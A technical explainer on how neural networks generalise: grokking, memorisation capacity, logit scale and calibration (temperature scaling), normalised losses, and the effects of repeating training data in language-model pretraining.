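### Grokking

In Zhang's experiment, the two runs use different labels. Grokking is a harder case because only the amount of training changes.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The network trained on a random half of the 9,312 possible equations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about numerical order. Training accuracy was nearly perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about step 100,000, and approached 100 per cent only near step 1,000,000. The held-out cross-entropy rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000,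 then began to fall.

At step 10,000 this network seemed to have only memorised its training examples, but by step 1,000,000 it could solve division problems it had not seen. Its training error was about zero at both steps. A penalty that depends only on the hypothesis class and the training data, including the labels, has the same value at both steps, so only a penalty that depends on the weights can differ between them.

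Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the weights were changing well before test accuracy did. In networks trained on modular addition, they worked out the algorithm, which turns each number into a rotation around a circle and adds numbers by combining rotations. The network first memorised the answers, then gradually built the rotation mechanism, and finally lost its memorising components. A network can therefore be progressing towards a general solution while its test loss is flat or rising. One explanation, reported in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that weight decay favours the general mechanism because it is more efficient. But weight decay cannot be essential, since Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run.

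Grokking also occurs outside deep networks. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it occurs in linear regression with more weights than examples, trained by gradient descent with weight decay, and that changing the training settings can lengthen the delay or remove it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) quantitatively analyses a simple setting in which the delay appears without weight decay.

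Long delays before generalisation seem to be uncommon in ordinary training. Power and colleagues saw them when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise, and with more data, training and test accuracy stayed closer together. *Omnigrok* (2022) induced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a slightly unusual set-up. Language models train on most of their text about once, so the original definition does not carry over directly, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) compared grammar questions whose key phrase had appeared in a stretch of the training text with questions whose key phrase had not. It found delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena, but without the near-zero training loss of the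 original case.

### Storage capacity in bits per weight

A network can fit only a limited number of random labels, and Morris and colleagues used their random strings to measure this limit for language models. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 704 bits. As the number of strings grew, the total amount by which the loss fell below their entropy rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since better training might store more.

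A model's limited capacity sets a minimum training loss. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a million weights can store about 5,100 strings. If it trains on 10,000, at least 3.4 million of their 7.0 million bits remain unstored, and its training loss cannot go below about 3.7 nats per token. If the figure carries over to ordinary text, a model trained on 20 tokens per weight can use memorisation to lower its training loss to at most 0.12 nats per token below the text's entropy, and reaching that limit would take all its capacity. This does not limit how far its test loss can lie above the entropy.

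On real text, Morris and colleagues found that test loss got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns. They call this change "grokking", but they saw it by comparing models trained on different amounts of data, whereas the delay Power and colleagues reported occurs within a single training run.

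Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether spare capacity accounts for the delay within a run. It did not in modular division, where some small transformers generalised without delay despite having more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers. They then measured how long each size of model took to learn division and how long it took to fit an equal amount of random labels. Delays became consistent near the size at which memorising became faster than learning division. Across ten prime moduli, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the delays typically began at a size about 32 per cent smaller than predicted. What a network memorises therefore depends on how fast it can memorise as well as on its capacity.

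Estimates of capacity vary with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates at 2 to 4 bits per weight, but Song and Ye's transformers stored only 0.785. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues obtained 2.04 to 2.19 on larger sets of random facts. They found that the model size needed to memorise a dataset depended heavily on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings. They also cite a proof that roughly √N weights are enough to memorise N facts. For yes-or-no facts, each weight would then have to carry about √N bits. When N is 50,000, that is about 220 bits, far more than the 16 or 32 that models use.

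In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained all the weights of a small language model and found that it stored 3.95 bits per weight, close to Morris's result. They also trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a network whose own weights stay fixed. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight after the longest training, and 14 to 34 per cent less after one-sixteenth as much training. When the fixed network had random weights, an adapter stored 0.71 bits per weight. The network's output layer kept the largest logit at about 3.8, so no token could have a probability much above 2 per cent. Adding a single trainable number that multiplied all the logits raised the amount stored to 3.23 bits per weight.

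## Confidence: how the size of a network's outputs drives test cross-entropy

Cross-entropy depends on the size of a network's logits as well as their order, which is why one trainable multiplier made such a difference to the adapters in Tan's experiment. Multiplying every logit of a trained classifier by the same positive factor changes the probabilities but not which logit is highest, so the predicted classes and the error rate stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that a factor above 1 never lowers the probability of the predicted class. The network therefore becomes more confident in its wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

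### One classifier at three scales

With two classes, the cross-entropy on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, the correct class's logit minus the other one. The margin is negative when the network is wrong. Suppose a network has a margin of 5 on every training example. On new data it has a margin of 5 in 95 per cent of cases and −2 in the other 5 per cent. The table shows the effect of multiplying all its logits by 1, 4 and 10.

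| Factor | Training cross-entropy (nats) | Test cross-entropy (nats) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.11 | 95% |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.40 | 95% |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1.00 | 95% |

At a factor of 10, the network is still right 95 per cent of the time, but its test loss is higher than the 0.69 nats of a coin toss. For a large factor s, the loss on a correct prediction is almost zero and the loss on a wrong one is about s times the size of its negative margin. The test loss here is therefore about s × 0.05 × 2, or 0.1s, which grows without limit as s increases.

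The example requires only that some test margins are negative, unlike the training margins. Such a difference is normal because training fits the weights to the training examples. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) analyses this in a linear model, where the optimiser finds a direction that exploits accidental correlations in the sample, so the logits cluster more tightly on the training data than on new data.

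### Why training raises the factor

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its outputs by a larger factor always lowers its training loss, so larger weights can always reduce that loss further.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) works out how fast the weights grow in a simple case. The classifier is linear, so its margin on an example is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, and training uses no weight decay or other limit on the size of the weights.

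The growth rate can be derived from a model with a single weight w and a single training example whose margin is w. When w is large, the loss and the size of its slope are both about e^(−w). A gradient step of size η therefore adds about η·e^(−w) to w, which increases e^w by about η. After t steps, e^w is about ηt, so w is about ln(ηt) and the training loss is about 1/(ηt). With η = 1, the weight reaches 10 after about 22,000 steps and 20 after about 485 million.

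With many weights and examples, each example pulls on the weights with a strength proportional to e^(−margin), so the examples with the smallest margins soon dominate. Soudry and colleagues prove that the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ·ln t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its direction maximises the smallest training margin for weights of a given length. If ŵ misclassifies any new examples, the test loss eventually grows in proportion to ln t, as it did with s in the table. Meanwhile the direction of the weights is still approaching that of ŵ, with an error that shrinks only like 1/ln t for almost all datasets. The classifier can therefore keep improving long after its training loss has become negligible.

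Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. The norm in the table is the length of the last layer's weights, treated as one vector.

| Epoch | Norm | Training loss | Validation loss | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 4% | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.6% | 11.1% |
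| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 0.07% | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 0% | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 0% | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by over a quarter. The theorem fits this network only roughly. The norm did grow slowly, by about 2.2 on average for each doubling of the epochs, but the training loss fell much faster than 1/t, dropping about 3,300-fold while the number of epochs grew 80-fold. This is not surprising, since the theorem describes the long-run behaviour of linear models, or of deep networks where only one layer is still changing.

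### Which examples cause the rise

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported the same divergence on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a 110-layer ResNet and lowered the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250. Test loss and test error both dropped immediately, but then the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent. Guo and colleagues concluded that these networks overfit in their probabilities rather than in their classifications.

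If growing logits are responsible, the extra loss should come entirely from mistakes. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues checked this in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020). They split the test loss of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 into two averages, one over the images it classified correctly and one over those it misclassified. From epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped, the average loss rose sharply on misclassified images but continued to fall on correctly classified ones. The predicted probabilities became more concentrated in both groups, so the network was also growing more certain of its wrong answers.

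Guo and colleagues also measured calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated network makes predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 per cent of them are correct. To measure miscalibration, they sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. On CIFAR-100, the average difference was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer ResNet and 4.9 for LeNet, a much older five-layer design. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks trained with less weight decay, although Guo and colleagues do not claim that these features cause the miscalibration.

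### Temperature scaling

If the only problem is that the logits are too large, dividing them all by a suitable number should bring the loss back down. Guo and colleagues call this temperature scaling. After training, they keep the network's weights fixed and divide every logit by a single number T, the temperature, which they choose to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out examples.

In the two-class example, suppose the network has a factor of 10 after training and a test loss of 1.00 nats. The best temperature, about 12.4, reduces the factor to 0.81 and the test loss to 0.106, while the training loss rises from almost zero to 0.018. Reducing the factor further would raise the loss on the 95 per cent of predictions that are correct by more than it would lower the loss on the mistakes.

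The training data cannot supply T. The slope of the loss on one example, as the factor s increases, is

(average of the logits, weighted by the predicted probabilities) − (logit of the correct class)

When the network classifies an example correctly, the correct logit is the largest, so it exceeds any such average and the slope is negative at every s. If the training error is zero, the best temperature for the training data is therefore as close to zero as possible. On held-out data, misclassified examples contribute positive slopes, which cancel the negative ones at some finite s.

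These are some of Guo's results. The error rate is the same before and after scaling.

| Dataset and network | Test error | Test loss before | Test loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 15.57% | 0.469 | 0.459 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.21% | 0.329 | 0.210 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 44.92% | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 22.31% | 0.896 | 0.866 |

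On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's raw test loss is only 0.17 nats lower than LeNet's, even though the ResNet makes far fewer mistakes. After scaling corrects for overconfidence, the gap is 0.61 nats.

More elaborate corrections did not help much. Fitting a separate multiplier for each class gave nearly equal values, so most of the miscalibration came from the overall scale of the logits. A full linear transformation of the logits, which has about 10,000 adjustable parameters for CIFAR-100, overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised the ResNet's test loss to 2.56. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction after training.

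Other methods keep the logits from growing so large during training. Mukhoti and colleagues use the focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class and γ is a chosen constant. Examples that the network already predicts confidently then contribute very little, so there is less pressure to enlarge the weights. Wei and colleagues scale each example's logit vector to a fixed length. The loss then has a positive lower bound, even for a perfect classifier. With ten classes and a length of 1, that bound is 0.80 nats, so in practice they use a much greater length.

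### What rescaling leaves behind

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) divides test cross-entropy into refinement error and calibration error. Refinement error is the lowest test loss obtainable by any fixed rule that converts the network's probabilities into new ones. Calibration error is the rest of the test loss, which is the part such a rule could repair.

Temperature scaling is one such rule, so it may remove only part of the calibration error. In the two-class example, every prediction with a margin of size 2 is wrong. A rule that reversed those predictions and made all predictions certain would bring the loss to zero, but no temperature can do that. Berta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling removes all of the calibration error in a more natural setting, where two equally common classes have Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. If a linear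 classifier does better than chance on these classes, some rescaling of its weights brings the calibration error to zero without changing the refinement error.

Calibration error and refinement error reach their minima at different times during training. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, refinement error was still falling after calibration error had begun to rise. The epoch with the lowest validation loss, which is the one usually kept, therefore comes too late to minimise calibration error and too early to minimise refinement error. Berta and colleagues instead fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling. On three image datasets, this gave a lower final test loss than choosing the epoch first and scaling afterwards. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets they tried, though results on the small ones were noisier.

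Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the validation error instead of the validation loss, because a rising loss may reflect only growing weights. This advice is safe only if the direction of the weights is still improving. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the direction is not improving. The labels are noisy, so no classifier can predict them perfectly, but a linear classifier can fit all the training labels because there are at least as many input dimensions as training examples. The test loss goes to infinity if gradient descent runs for ever, but with the right stopping time it approaches the entropy of the labels as the dataset grows. That time depends on the unknown true weights, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

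They also prove a result about error rates, which don't change when the outputs are rescaled. For a class of these problems, every classifier that fits all the training labels exceeds the best possible error rate by at least a constant divided by √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. Halving this lower limit requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Stopping training early avoids this limit. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, which probably explains why Soudry's network kept improving as it fitted all the training labels.

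### Confidence in language models

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports a similar divergence in ordinary language models. Their validation loss began to rise during pretraining, but their scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving. A model gets a multiple-choice question right when the correct answer has a lower loss than the alternatives, and the gap between those losses was still widening.

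Scale matters more when a model samples its answers from its predicted probabilities, as language models often do. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) measures the chance that at least one of N sampled answers to a mathematics problem is right. It finds that further training with cross-entropy makes models overconfident in their most probable answer, which lowers this chance when N is large. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, then 100 samples include it 63 per cent of the time. If growing confidence in a wrong answer that was already the most probable reduces this probability to 0.0001, then 100 samples include the right answer 1 per cent of the time.

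Models trained in a single pass over their text are often well calibrated, according to research reviewed by Berta and colleagues. Fine-tuning, which usually makes several passes over a small dataset, tends to make them overconfident.

### Liao's experiment: the same training loss, different test losses

Scale can also affect comparisons between networks with the same training loss. In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) trained a five-layer convolutional network with about 189,000 weights on CIFAR-10. They trained it for 30 epochs with some fraction of the training labels shuffled, then for 80 epochs with all the labels correct. To match the training losses, they kept the version from each run whose loss was closest to 0.006 nats.

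All these networks had the same architecture, zero training error and nearly the same training loss. But the more labels had been shuffled in the first stage, the higher their test loss and test error. Starting from larger random weights instead of shuffled labels had a similar effect.

Liao and colleagues then removed the effect of scale by dividing each layer's weights by their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), so that every layer had norm 1. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies all the logits by that number, provided that the later layers have no added constants. Normalising every layer therefore divides the logits by the product of all the norms and leaves every classification unchanged. They took the idea from *Theory IIIb* (Poggio, Liao and colleagues, 2018), which argues that training drives the normalised weights towards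 a solution of minimum norm.

After normalisation, the test losses fell almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the training losses. For a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, with different amounts of shuffling in the first stage, the line was

test loss = 0.836 × training loss + 0.377

The fit had an R² of 0.9998, where 1 would be perfect, and a typical error of 0.00005 nats. Liao and colleagues found similar lines for other architectures, handwritten digits and CIFAR-100. Networks trained on entirely random labels also lay close to the line where test and training loss are equal. They took this as evidence that a classical generalisation bound is tight for normalised networks, since a bound with a very small penalty would keep test loss close to training loss. They wrote that their result contradicts the title of Zhang's paper on rethinking generalisation, although they accepted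 Zhang's claims for unnormalised networks.

### Why the line passes through chance

Liao's line meets the diagonal, where test loss equals training loss, at

0.377 / (1 − 0.836) = 2.30 nats

The fitted line meets the diagonal at 2.30, which is ln 10, the chance-level cross-entropy for ten classes. Other fits cross at or near the same value. Dividing by a different kind of norm gave a line with slope 0.8358 and intercept 0.3783, which meets the diagonal at 2.30. A fit to networks trained without shuffled labels meets it at 2.30, and one for handwritten digits at 2.32.

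The reason is that normalisation makes the logits tiny. Write z(y) for the correct class's logit, z̄ for the average of all K logits and v for their variance across the classes. For small logits, the cross-entropy on an example is

−z(y) + ln[exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))] ≈ ln K − [z(y) − z̄] + v/2

The last term is negligible because it involves the squares of tiny numbers. We call the term in square brackets the lead of the correct class. Normalised cross-entropy is then ln K minus the average lead. On Liao's line, the average lead on test images was about 0.836 times the average lead on training images. If both leads were zero, both losses would be ln 10, which is why the line passes through that point.

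An appendix to the paper gives figures for checking this. In a normalised network for handwritten digits, the highest logit averaged 0.0267 over the training images, compared with 60.56 before normalisation, so the product of the norms was about 2,270. If the other nine logits are zero, an image with the average highest logit has an exact loss of 2.27860 nats, and the approximation without its last term gives 2.27857. Although the network classifies its training images almost perfectly, after normalisation it gives the correct digit in such an image a probability of only 10.2 per cent.

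Liao's normalisation is therefore temperature scaling with a very large temperature T. Temperature scaling normally chooses T to match the network's confidence to its accuracy. Dividing by the product of the norms lowers confidence much further, so an overconfident network becomes barely more confident than a uniform guess.

### Why a small normalised gap need not mean good prediction

If all the logits lie within a small distance ε of zero, every class gets a probability between e^(−2ε)/K and e^(2ε)/K. The loss on any example is then within 2ε of ln K, the loss from a uniform guess, so training and test loss must be close to each other. In the two-class example, multiplying the logits by 0.001 gives a training loss of 0.6906 and a test loss of 0.6908. The gap shrinks from 0.11 to 0.0002 nats, but the classifier misclassifies the same examples.

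The same caution applies to the excellent fit. An R² of 0.9998 with a typical error of 0.00005 nats implies that the networks' normalised test losses had a standard deviation of only about 0.003 nats, so the error is tiny partly because the losses hardly differ. The choice of norm unsurprisingly made no difference, because rescaling a network multiplies its training and test leads by the same number, which moves it along the line.

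A network trained on random labels is near the diagonal for the same reason. Its average lead on test images is about zero, so its test loss is about ln 10. On the training images its lead is positive but very small once normalised. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) explains that such a network has much smaller normalised margins on its training examples, and can reach a low loss only by making its weights larger. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) also found smaller normalised margins on random labels.

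Two of Liao's fitted lines give estimates of these gaps. The line through both true-label and random-label networks has a slope of 0.9642 and an intercept of 0.0844. It reaches a test loss of ln 10 at a training loss of about 2.3006, so the random-label networks had a gap of about 0.002 nats. The line through the true-label networks alone has a slope of 0.8117 and an intercept of 0.4333. The two lines cross at a training loss of 2.288 and a test loss of 2.290, so the true-label networks must lie roughly there, with a gap of about 0.0025 nats. By this estimate, networks that had learned nothing useful had a gap at least as small as networks that had learned to recognise the images.

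Networks trained on true labels kept more than 80 per cent of their training lead on new images, while those trained on random labels kept none.

This undermines reading the line as a tight bound. Liao and colleagues cite the intercept of 0.0844 as a small penalty, but a useful bound on the test loss of the true-label networks would have to be below 2.303. Those networks have a training loss of about 2.288, so the penalty would have to be less than 0.015 nats. A penalty of 0.0844 gives a vacuous bound of 2.37. The intercept also comes from measured test losses, whereas a bound's penalty has to be computed without them. Normalisation leaves training and test error unchanged, so it doesn't resolve Zhang's challenge either.

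Part of Liao's finding holds up. Among networks with zero training error, those with a lower normalised training loss generally had a lower test error, and this loss can be computed from the training data alone. The ordinary training loss did not show these differences because the worse networks had larger weights, which compensated for their smaller leads. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the ranking will always hold. The useful quantity is how far the normalised training loss lies below ln 10, which measures how well the network separates its training examples for weights of a given size.

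## Repeated training data in language models

Liao's networks went through their training images 110 times. Large language models are typically trained on most of their text only once or a few times, and their generalisation gap is tiny. This may change, because text is becoming scarce relative to computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold a year. Developers can use the extra computing power to train on the same text more times, but after enough repetition the test loss starts to rise.

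### Why the gap is small after one pass

The loss logged during a single pass is a loss on new text, because the program measures it on each batch before using that batch to change the weights. If w stands for the weights at that moment, then

expected loss of w on the batch = L(w)

where L(w) is the test cross-entropy of the model with weights w. Each point on the recorded training curve is therefore an unbiased, if noisy, estimate of the current model's test loss. This requires the batches to be random draws from the same source, and it fails if the corpus contains several copies of the same page.

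The finished model's loss on its training text is measured after all the training batches have changed the weights, which creates a gap between this loss and the test loss. A calculation for plain gradient descent shows how. Let g be the gradient of the loss on one batch, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and let G be the gradient of the test loss. An update with a small step size η changes the weights by −ηg. This lowers the loss on the batch by about η|g|², where |g|² is the sum of the squared slopes, and the test loss by about η(g·G), where g·G is the sum of the products of matching slopes.

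On the first pass through the data, the average of g over all possible next batches is G, so the average fall in test loss is η|G|². The average fall in the batch's own loss is η(|G|² + V), where V is the variance of g from batch to batch, summed over all the weights. The difference, ηV, comes from fitting peculiarities of the batch that don't help the model predict other text.

After one pass, each batch has contributed a single update of this kind, and later updates on other text may have partly undone its effect. On a second pass, the weights already depend on the batch, so the first equation no longer holds and the recorded loss tends to be lower than the test loss. Further epochs keep fitting the weights to the same peculiarities of the training text, while the useful part of the gradient shrinks as the model learns what that text has in common with new text.

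Studies of repeated text need a separate validation set. The runs behind the Chinchilla scaling law could use training loss, but *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) had to use held-out loss because repetition can cause extreme overfitting.

### From diminishing returns to harm

Later work builds on experiments in which Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion weights, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They trained one model with 8.7 billion weights for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens. The first model's final validation loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than the second's.

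They summarised the value of repetition with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + 15U·(1 − e^(−(n−1)/15))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, n is the number of epochs, and 15 is a value fitted to the experiments. Training for four epochs is equivalent to training once on about 3.7U fresh tokens, and training for 16 epochs is equivalent to about 10.5U. The equivalent amount never exceeds 16U, however many epochs the model trains for.

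According to this formula, repeating data eventually stops reducing the loss but never raises it. However, some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models did get worse, including some trained for 44 epochs, whose loss began to rise partway through training. They left this effect out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it.

Test loss is training loss plus the gap, so it falls only as long as training loss falls faster than the gap grows. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) models the two separately for small specialised corpora, using a falling power law for training loss and a rising one for the gap. In an invented example, the training loss after n epochs is 3/n^0.2 nats and the gap is 0.05·n^0.8 nats. The test loss is then 3.05 after one epoch, reaches its minimum of 2.18 at epoch 15 and rises to 2.65 by epoch 60, while the training loss falls throughout, from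 3.00 to 1.32.

Recent experiments show the same pattern in real models. Kim and colleagues trained models of four sizes on 200 million tokens of web text. They used the usual amount of weight decay and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size. For a model with 300 million weights, validation loss fell and then rose as they increased the number of epochs, while training loss kept falling.

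The model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million, even though each trained for its own best number of epochs. The difference was only about 0.02 nats, and the larger model also had fewer layers, so its size may not be the only reason. But the smaller model also did slightly better on corpora of 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. When all four sizes trained for four epochs, larger models had lower training loss, but beyond some size their validation loss rose.

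Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million weights on 75 million tokens for 100 epochs. Its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.015 nats at epoch 16, then rose for the rest of the run. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, varied corpus size and model size separately. In every case, training loss kept falling after validation loss began to rise. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, included runs that trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens.

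The table shows the number of epochs that gave the lowest validation loss in these experiments. Kim's figures are for the usual weight decay and are approximate, because Kim's experiments used only epoch counts that were powers of two.

| Experiment | Weights | Distinct tokens | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 150 million | 75 million | 16 |
| Yang and colleagues | 85 million | 10 million | 14 |
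| Yang and colleagues | 85 million | 100 million | 9 |
| Yang and colleagues | 11 million | 100 million | 21 |
| Yang and colleagues | 680 million | 100 million | 6 |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 200 million | 8 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 4 |
| Chai and Xiong | 127 million | 1 billion | 15 |
| Chai and Xiong | 2 billion | 1 billion | 4 |

On a fixed corpus, larger models reach their minimum test loss earlier. In Yang's experiments, they also generally reached a lower minimum, provided that training stopped in time.

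The effect of corpus size on the best number of epochs is less clear. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the best number fell from 14 to 9 as the corpus grew tenfold. In Kim and colleagues' runs, it rose with corpus size once they had tuned the weight decay. The results may disagree because Yang and colleagues used no weight decay and kept the learning rate constant, whereas Kim and colleagues lowered theirs to zero by the end of each run.

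Chai and Xiong also measured the cost of repetition directly, by comparing each repeated run with a run on the same total amount of fresh text. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was approximately

0.0203·z^1.07, where z = (n − 1)·N/U

N is the number of weights, and n and U are the number of epochs and of distinct tokens, as before. For a model with 300 million weights trained for five epochs, repetition adds about 0.004 bits per byte to the loss with 6 billion distinct tokens and about 0.09 with 300 million. The formula also explains why some studies find that large models tolerate less repetition and others do not: z grows with the model if the corpus stays the same, but depends only on the number of epochs if the corpus grows in proportion to the model.

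A second epoch was nearly as good as new text in these experiments, with each repeated token worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new ones. But of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single epoch on the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss. An effective-data formula like Muennighoff's cannot represent such runs, because it never gives repeated text a negative value. The order of the text also matters. For the same number of repetitions, repeating one portion of the corpus several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

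### Errors that models share and errors that differ

Yang and colleagues explain the rise by considering the average prediction of several models trained independently on the same data. Some errors, such as those caused by peculiarities of the training sample, are common to all the models. Others depend on each model's random starting point and partly cancel in the average.

For squared error, the calculation is short. Let S be the expected square of one model's error, and let C be the expected product of the errors of two different models on the same input. The error of an average of E models is the sum of their errors divided by E. Squaring that sum gives E squares and E(E − 1) products of different models' errors, all divided by E². The expected squared error of the average is therefore

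[E·S + E(E − 1)·C]/E² = C + (S − C)/E

The shared part, C, stays the same however many models there are. Averaging four models divides the differing part, S − C, by four.

Yang and colleagues analyse how these two parts change during training in a random-feature model, which passes its inputs through a fixed random transformation and trains only the weights that combine the results. They set the number of weights equal to the number of training examples, the point at which such models' test error can peak in the pattern called double descent, and assume that the labels contain no noise. Under these assumptions, the shared part stays bounded late in training, while the differing part grows in proportion to the square root of the training time. The rise in test loss comes from the differing part, which averaging reduces, so an average of many models can benefit from longer training than a single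 model can.

This theory concerns squared error in a random-feature model, whereas a language model is a transformer trained on cross-entropy. A transformer also learns its own features, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a quantitative link between the two models would have to account for this. When the number of weights differs from the number of examples, the theory predicts that the growth eventually stops.

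They have a separate result for cross-entropy. If E models' logits are averaged at a fixed point in training, the expected loss is approximately

loss of an average of infinitely many models + v/(2E)

where v measures how far the individual models' logits stray from their average. The 1/E pattern therefore carries over, but this formula does not predict how v changes as training goes on.

Yang and colleagues measured that change by training 20 models on the same 20 million tokens. The part of the loss that averaging could remove fell roughly as 1/E, as expected. That part stayed almost constant for the first 1,000 updates (between six and seven epochs), then grew about tenfold by epoch 40. This is better evidence about language models than the random-feature theory, because it shows the part that differs between models growing in transformers trained on cross-entropy.

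Averaging several models can also give a lower loss than training one larger model. On 100 million tokens, an average of four models with 85 million weights each had a validation loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model twice as wide, which had as many weights as the four together and the same training budget. Across six model sizes, the difference ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 nats per token.

Yang's larger models had no weight decay, which puts them at a disadvantage because large models need it most when text is repeated. But Kim and colleagues found that averaging still had an advantage after they tuned the weight decay. They estimated that a single model could get no lower than 3.43 nats on their 200 million tokens, however large it was. Averaging more and more models with 300 million weights lowered the estimated limit to 3.34.

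The training settings that work best for a group of averaged models differ from those that work best for a single model. Kim and colleagues chose settings to suit a large group, with more epochs and less weight decay. A single model trained this way had a loss of 3.71 nats, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size, but eight of them combined had a loss of 3.32. If the part of the loss due to differences between models falls exactly as 1/E, where E is the number of models, these figures imply that this part is 0.45 nats for a single model and that the loss shared by all the models is 3.26. Kim and colleagues estimated a similar limit, 3.27, by fitting a curve to smaller groups. Some of the gain may come from reduced overconfidence, because averaging shrinks logits on which the models disagree.

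### What delays the rise

Muennighoff's expectation about regularisation has largely proved correct at the scales tested. With up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, Kim's 1.4-billion-weight model overtook the 600-million-weight one, and loss fell steadily as model size increased. The best number of epochs doubled for all four models, to 16 for the two smaller ones and 8 for the two larger ones.

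Another approach is to change the text slightly each time the model reads it. Chen and colleagues replaced 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones but still trained the model to predict the original text. The minimum loss fell from 4.015 to 3.841 nats and came at epoch 28 instead of epoch 16. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second prediction task with randomly masked inputs. This lowered validation loss in models with 72 million to 1.4 billion weights, even when they already used strong weight decay.

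Validation loss can reach its minimum later without reaching a lower value. In one of Chen's tests, the model had to predict a token one to five places ahead, with each distance equally likely. Validation loss reached its minimum at epoch 32, twice as late as without this change, but the minimum was practically the same, at 4.016 nats. When the next token remained the most common target, the minimum fell to 3.870 nats.

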